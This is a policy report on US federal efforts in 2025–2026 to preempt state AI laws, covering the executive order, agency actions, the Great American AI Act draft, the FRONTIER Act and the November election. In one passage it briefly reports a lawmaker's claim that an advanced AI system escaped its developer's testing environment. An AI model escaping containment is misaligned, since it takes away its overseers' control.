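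The administration's answer is in section 5, which requires the notice to explain how a "fragmented State regulatory landscape for AI" threatens broadband projects, the growth of AI services that need fast networks, and the program's goal of universal access. The statute also permits "any use determined necessary" by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that runs BEAD, to advance the program's goals. But the power to approve uses of the money does not obviously include the power to disqualify a state for a law unrelated to broadband, such as a rule on hiring software.

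No court has had to resolve this because NTIA did not issue the notice on time. Days before the deadline, the agency said it was "taking additional time" to review comments on how states might use the funds. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators in April that he expected a plan within two months. In June members of a subcommittee of Guthrie's committee pressed NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, about the delay, and she promised them guidance "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026).

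Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026) reported that neither the guidance nor the AI notice had appeared by late September. A group of senators, including Republicans Susan Collins and Bill Cassidy, wrote to demand the guidance. Earlier that month NTIA had announced that some of the leftover money would pay for a new round of construction bids, but it postponed decisions on other uses, according to Neenan's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026).

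So the administration held back billions of dollars, but from all states, whatever their AI laws. Construction money moved ahead separately. NTIA had approved nearly all of the states' final plans by September, and California accepted its funding in November. California contested some of the conditions, but *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) identified the state rules at issue as net neutrality, which requires internet providers to treat traffic equally, and the duty of some phone companies to serve every customer in their area.

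Under Section 5, every federal agency also had to consider attaching conditions to its discretionary grants. An agency could require a state not to enact a conflicting AI law, or to sign a binding agreement not to enforce one while the state received the money. As of mid-June, the Associated Press had found no indication that the White House had withheld funds under the order.

Despite the threat, state legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and Republicans sponsored some of them, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press. In Illinois, legislators of both parties voted almost unanimously to require developers of the most advanced models to hire independent auditors. "I don’t know if you’ve met Illinois, but we’re pretty independent," said the bill's sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen. Legislators had narrowed their bills since the earlier fights over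 algorithmic bias, partly because of governors' vetoes.

### The FCC and a federal disclosure rule

Section 6 requires the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The chairman must do so within 90 days after Commerce identifies the onerous state laws, so Commerce's delay also postpones the FCC's deadline. Brendan Carr, the chairman, told Congress that the FCC would open a proceeding and was "open-minded on where that goes", according to FedScoop.

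This part of the order could in principle produce real preemption, but it is unclear whether Congress ever gave the FCC power over AI developers. The question had already arisen in an FCC inquiry into obstacles to building wired networks. In response, 23 attorneys general listed state laws on matters such as rent-setting software and AI scams, and argued that none was "remotely related to limiting the entry or operation of telecommunications networks", according to Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down*. The privacy group EPIC (2026) and two allies also told the commission that it had no such jurisdiction.

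Judging by the FCC's inquiry, the administration's best reply is that some state AI laws may obstruct the companies that build and run networks. That argument could justify preempting a rule on how a phone company uses AI to manage its traffic. It would be harder to apply to state laws requiring chatbot developers to publish their safety plans, which are the laws a national reporting standard would replace.

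### The FTC and "truthful outputs"

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. Section 7 gave its chairman until March 11 to issue a policy statement explaining when that ban preempts state laws that require changes to an AI model's truthful outputs. The commission published a proposed version on July 1, sixteen weeks late, according to *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026).

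The FTC argues that a company that secretly distorts its AI system's answers to serve an ideological goal may be deceiving customers who expect accuracy. It also argues that a state law requiring the company to distort its answers conflicts with the federal ban on deception, so federal law prevails. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) gave Colorado's act as an example and described such a law as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme." The commissioners approved the notice 2 to 0 and took comments until July 31.

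The digital rights group EFF (2026) urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal. It argued that the commission had no authority to displace state laws that Congress had left alone, and that judging which AI answers are accurate enough would violate the First Amendment. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the proposal targets distortion toward undisclosed objectives. A company that adjusts a hiring model to satisfy a state law and tells its customers so could therefore apparently comply with both the state law and the FTC's policy.

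The order's phrase "truthful outputs" also fits a model that answers factual questions, such as the date of a historical event, better than one that scores job applicants. The scoring model makes predictions from past data, and correcting it for bias may make those predictions worse or better. Even a final statement from the FTC would mainly announce how the agency reads its statute, and courts would not have to accept that reading when a state defended its law.

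### The request for legislation

Section 8 of the executive order required David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, and the president's science adviser to draft a recommendation to Congress for a federal framework that would preempt conflicting state laws. The recommendation could not propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on AI computing and data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on how state governments buy and use AI. The advisers could add other exceptions.

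These exceptions apply only to the recommendation. Section 3 does not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law, and section 4 does not exempt such laws from the Commerce list. The White House said that it would not target state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children, but the order contains no such promise. The difference matters because the Justice Department made a filing in Minnesota against a law meant to protect people from fake nude images of themselves.

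Democrats introduced a bill to repeal the order. The bill would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. The White House sent Congress its own recommendation in March 2026.

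## The federal framework proposals of 2026

The White House sent Congress its framework on March 20, 2026, and Guthrie endorsed it immediately. The framework was a list of requests, so Congress still had to write a bill. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who had opposed the moratorium, published a broad draft in June and introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. The House referred the bill to Guthrie's committee.

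### The White House framework

David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the president's advisers on AI and science, prepared the four-page framework. It covered seven subjects, including children's safety, copyright, jobs and preemption, according to Roll Call's *White House AI framework calls for preemption of state laws*.

It sought broad preemption. States would keep their generally applicable laws, their zoning power over data centers, and control of their own AI purchases. But they could not regulate how companies develop AI or penalize a developer for what other people do with its product. If someone used a chatbot to write fraudulent emails, a state could prosecute that person but apparently could not fine the company that built the chatbot.

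The framework proposed light federal rules in return. AI platforms that minors are likely to use would need some assurance of their users' ages, such as a parent's word, and features that reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm. Congress would create no new rulemaking body for AI, and companies could apply for temporary exemptions from existing federal regulations. Congress would also make sure that national security agencies could understand the potential dangers of the most advanced models.

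Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, whose supporters include large technology firms, praised the framework for avoiding "alarmism" about unemployment. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it "another chance for tech companies to launch harmful products with no accountability."

Guthrie endorsed the framework in a joint statement with Speaker Johnson, Majority Leader Scalise and two other committee chairmen, Jim Jordan of Judiciary and Brian Babin of Science. They urged Congress to "take action" so that the country could "beat China in the global AI race." The statement put the House leadership behind preemption, but Republicans still disagreed about which federal rules should accompany it. Blackburn's own draft, released that week, would give AI developers a "duty of care" to prevent harm to users,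 while the framework included a warning to Congress against "open-ended liability."

### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on June 4 as a discussion draft, bill text published for comment before formal introduction. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described the 269-page text as focused mainly on model safety and AI's effects on workers.

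Its main safety duties would apply to large frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models and had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Each would have to publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model poses a "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The framework would also have to explain how the company secures its model weights (the numbers learned in training that determine the model's behavior), responds to serious incidents, and manages models it uses internally. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. The sponsors said the bill would also create federal standards for outside audits and whistleblower protection.

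The draft would write CAISI, the Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models, into law. At the time, CAISI existed at the administration's discretion. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the provision came from an older bipartisan bill. A director appointed by the secretary of commerce would oversee evaluations of AI systems from the United States and its competitors. The administration has since renamed the office the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026).

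The preemption clause would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years, but not laws on how people use or deploy one. According to an explanatory document from Trahan's office, the affected laws include California's AB 2013, which requires developers to post summaries of their training data, and part of another California law on marking AI-generated content. The document said that frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but the bill does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. State attorneys general could still enforce the federal standards.

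This was close to Obernolte's plan for a federal lane and a state lane, with the boundary drawn between developing a model and using it. That boundary is hard to apply. For example, a state might forbid chatbots to encourage self-harm when talking to children. The law concerns use, but a company might be able to comply only by retraining its model, and could argue that the state is therefore regulating development.

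### Objections to the June draft

Carson called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the minimum standards set by state laws into a federal maximum. His group had already run advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose it. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, welcomed the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control. But he said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", and that states had already done far more on child safety and consumer protection.

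Carson's argument is strongest on frontier safety. If the federal rules proved weak, California could not add stricter ones until the preemption expired. Steinhauser's examples are less convincing if the sponsors' reading of their draft is right, since most child safety and consumer laws regulate use. Safety groups replied that the clause would cover more laws in practice than its wording suggested, and the example of the self-harm law shows how that could happen.

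Supporters of broad preemption also had reasons to be dissatisfied with the draft. It left states free to regulate the use of AI, and companies would again face state laws on AI development after three years. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups.

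The sponsors defended the draft as a compromise. In *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, Rep. Jay Obernolte's office argued for "a clear national standard for how AI models are developed" that would still let states and parents protect children. The sponsors also said the bill would keep Congress engaged as the technology changed. An expiry date helps, because companies that want to keep the preemption would have to ask Congress to renew it.

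### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23 the same six members introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, or FRONTIER Act, as H.R. 9925. They had developed the bill as part of the June framework, but it dealt only with catastrophic risk. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, credited researchers and civil society groups with improving the initial draft (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

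The bill covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their duties grow with their size, as Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out:

- Every frontier developer must publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risks when it deploys the model, and must report serious safety incidents to the Commerce Department.
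- A large frontier developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. It must also publish and follow a risk framework, and hire an outside auditor each year to check that it has done so.
- A very large frontier developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. It must also retain an independent verification organization, a private assessor licensed by the Commerce Department.

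The FRONTIER Act counts spending as well as revenue, so a startup that raises billions to train models but has few customers could be a large developer under that bill and still escape the main duties of the June draft.

An auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework, which could be a weak one, while the independent verification organization judges whether the company's precautions are good enough. Under the bill, they are good enough if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That standard could permit a quite dangerous model if the verification organization expected it to be very useful. It also leaves difficult predictions to a private organization whose client is the company under review. The bill tries to protect the organization's independence with licensing and conflict-of-interest rules.

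If the assessor finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, including its use inside the company. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days unless the secretary renewed it based on new findings. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would make this procedure the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The procedure would therefore give the government a new power and developers some protection from improvised orders.

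A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would write the detailed rules. The White House framework opposed creating a new rulemaking body, though the sponsors can argue that they are adding an official to an existing department. The under secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so if better methods let companies train equally dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to amend the law to cover them.

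### What happened to preemption

The FRONTIER Act kept a preemption clause but changed its scope. Section 9 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States could still apply general laws, regulate companies that use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own agencies. The explicit exception for minors addresses much of the concern the June draft had raised about chatbot laws.

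Section 9 would displace fewer state laws than the June draft, but unlike that draft it has no expiry date, so the displacement would last unless Congress changed the law. States would still have a role in enforcement, because their attorneys general could choose to receive companies' reports and sue over violations of the transparency and verification rules. Weiser, Colorado's attorney general, had asked Congress for a similar arrangement.

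The clause is loosely worded. "New" obligations could mean any that go beyond federal law, or only those that a state enacts after the bill passes. On the second reading, California's SB 53 would survive, although the sponsors' summary lists it as a target. The incident-reporting clause also covers incidents involving any AI model, while the federal duty to report applies only to frontier developers. A state might therefore be barred from requiring reports from the makers of smaller models, even though federal law would not require them either.

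The proposals differ in how they would affect California's SB 53, California's AB 2013 and the original Colorado AI Act. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Both California laws took effect on January 1, 2026. Colorado has since repealed its act, so the Colorado row in the table describes what each measure would have done to the original version.

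| State law | 2025 moratorium (House text) | Trump's executive order | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No enforcement for ten years, with no federal substitute | Stays in force unless a court or a valid federal rule displaces it | Displaced for three years by federal safety rules | Disclosure and incident rules displaced with no end date; whistleblower rules probably survive |
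| California AB 2013 | No enforcement for ten years | Stays in force unless a court or a valid federal rule displaces it | Displaced for three years | Probably survives, because training-data summaries are not about catastrophic risk |
| Colorado AI Act (original) | No enforcement for ten years | Justice Department joined a suit against it; enforcement paused before repeal | Duties on users of AI survive; duties on developers could be displaced | Survives, because it concerned discrimination |

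SB 53 is the law most exposed to preemption by the FRONTIER Act, and also the one whose protections the bill comes closest to replacing. The act would leave in place most of the laws on hiring, political advertising and consumer disclosure that companies had cited when they complained of a patchwork, so a broadcaster or an employer operating in ten states would gain almost nothing from it.

### Guthrie's committee

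Guthrie was not one of the six sponsors of H.R. 9925, although he was probably referring to their June draft when he spoke of a good starting point on July 1. The House referred the bill to his committee and, for some provisions, to the Science Committee, so he could have scheduled a markup.

Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and a sponsor of the bill, pressed for a markup in September. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Subramanyam also wanted new language on containing AI systems after a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Another sponsor, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, had said in July that an advanced AI system had just broken out of its developer's testing environment. In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed only the bill's introduction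 and referral.

Guthrie had moved faster on children's online safety. His committee marked up legislation on it shortly before the White House published its framework, and he has his own bill, the KIDS Act (H.R. 7757). Roll Call noted that the framework's section on children, which emphasized parental controls, roughly followed House Republicans' approach at the markup. Guthrie could advance that agenda with the administration's support. A frontier safety bill would also set a national standard, but it would impose substantial duties on the largest AI companies.

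Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Trump still opposed AI regulation in mid-September. By then, members had introduced dozens of AI bills, according to Bullis's *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026). CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the coming recess until Congress passed safeguards. The request failed. WilmerHale's *What Companies Need to Know to Prepare for the Next Congress* (2026) noted that by mid-October Congress was out of session until after the election.

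### The November election

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3. By WilmerHale's mid-November count, they held 256 House seats to Republicans' 169 and 55 Senate seats to 44, with a few races undecided. When the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027*, 2026), Republicans will lose control of committee agendas and Guthrie will lose his chairmanship.

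Until then he could still hold a markup. But a bill would need at least seven Democratic votes in the Senate, and Democrats who expect to write their own version in January have little reason to vote for it. After the election, Guthrie publicly defended a different part of his technology agenda. Patteson and Merino (2026) reported in *Daily on Energy* on November 18 that he remained firmly opposed to a pause on data center development.

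Trahan (2026) argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, an essay published on December 1, that voters had backed limits on AI in the election and that Democrats could not wait until 2028 to deliver them. The election is weaker evidence of a mandate than she suggests. Hashim (2026) judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI had not decided people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures.

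Hashim nevertheless expected Congress to pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027, with narrower preemption and mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models. Democrats may struggle to agree on such a bill. Irwin, Hashim and Ford pointed out in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (2026) that the party's many new members hold differing views, and predicted that pressure to deliver would divide them. Smith thought in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) that the new majorities could bring a federal standard but would not end the patchwork of state laws.

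A Democratic bill would also need Republican help. With 55 senators, Democrats would need five Republicans to end debate. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need about 34 House Republicans and 12 Republican senators to override him, even if every Democrat voted to override. Hashim thought the scale of the defeat might make Trump more willing to sign. If it does not, Republicans who want state laws preempted will have some bargaining power even in the minority, because Democrats may need to offer preemption to get their votes.
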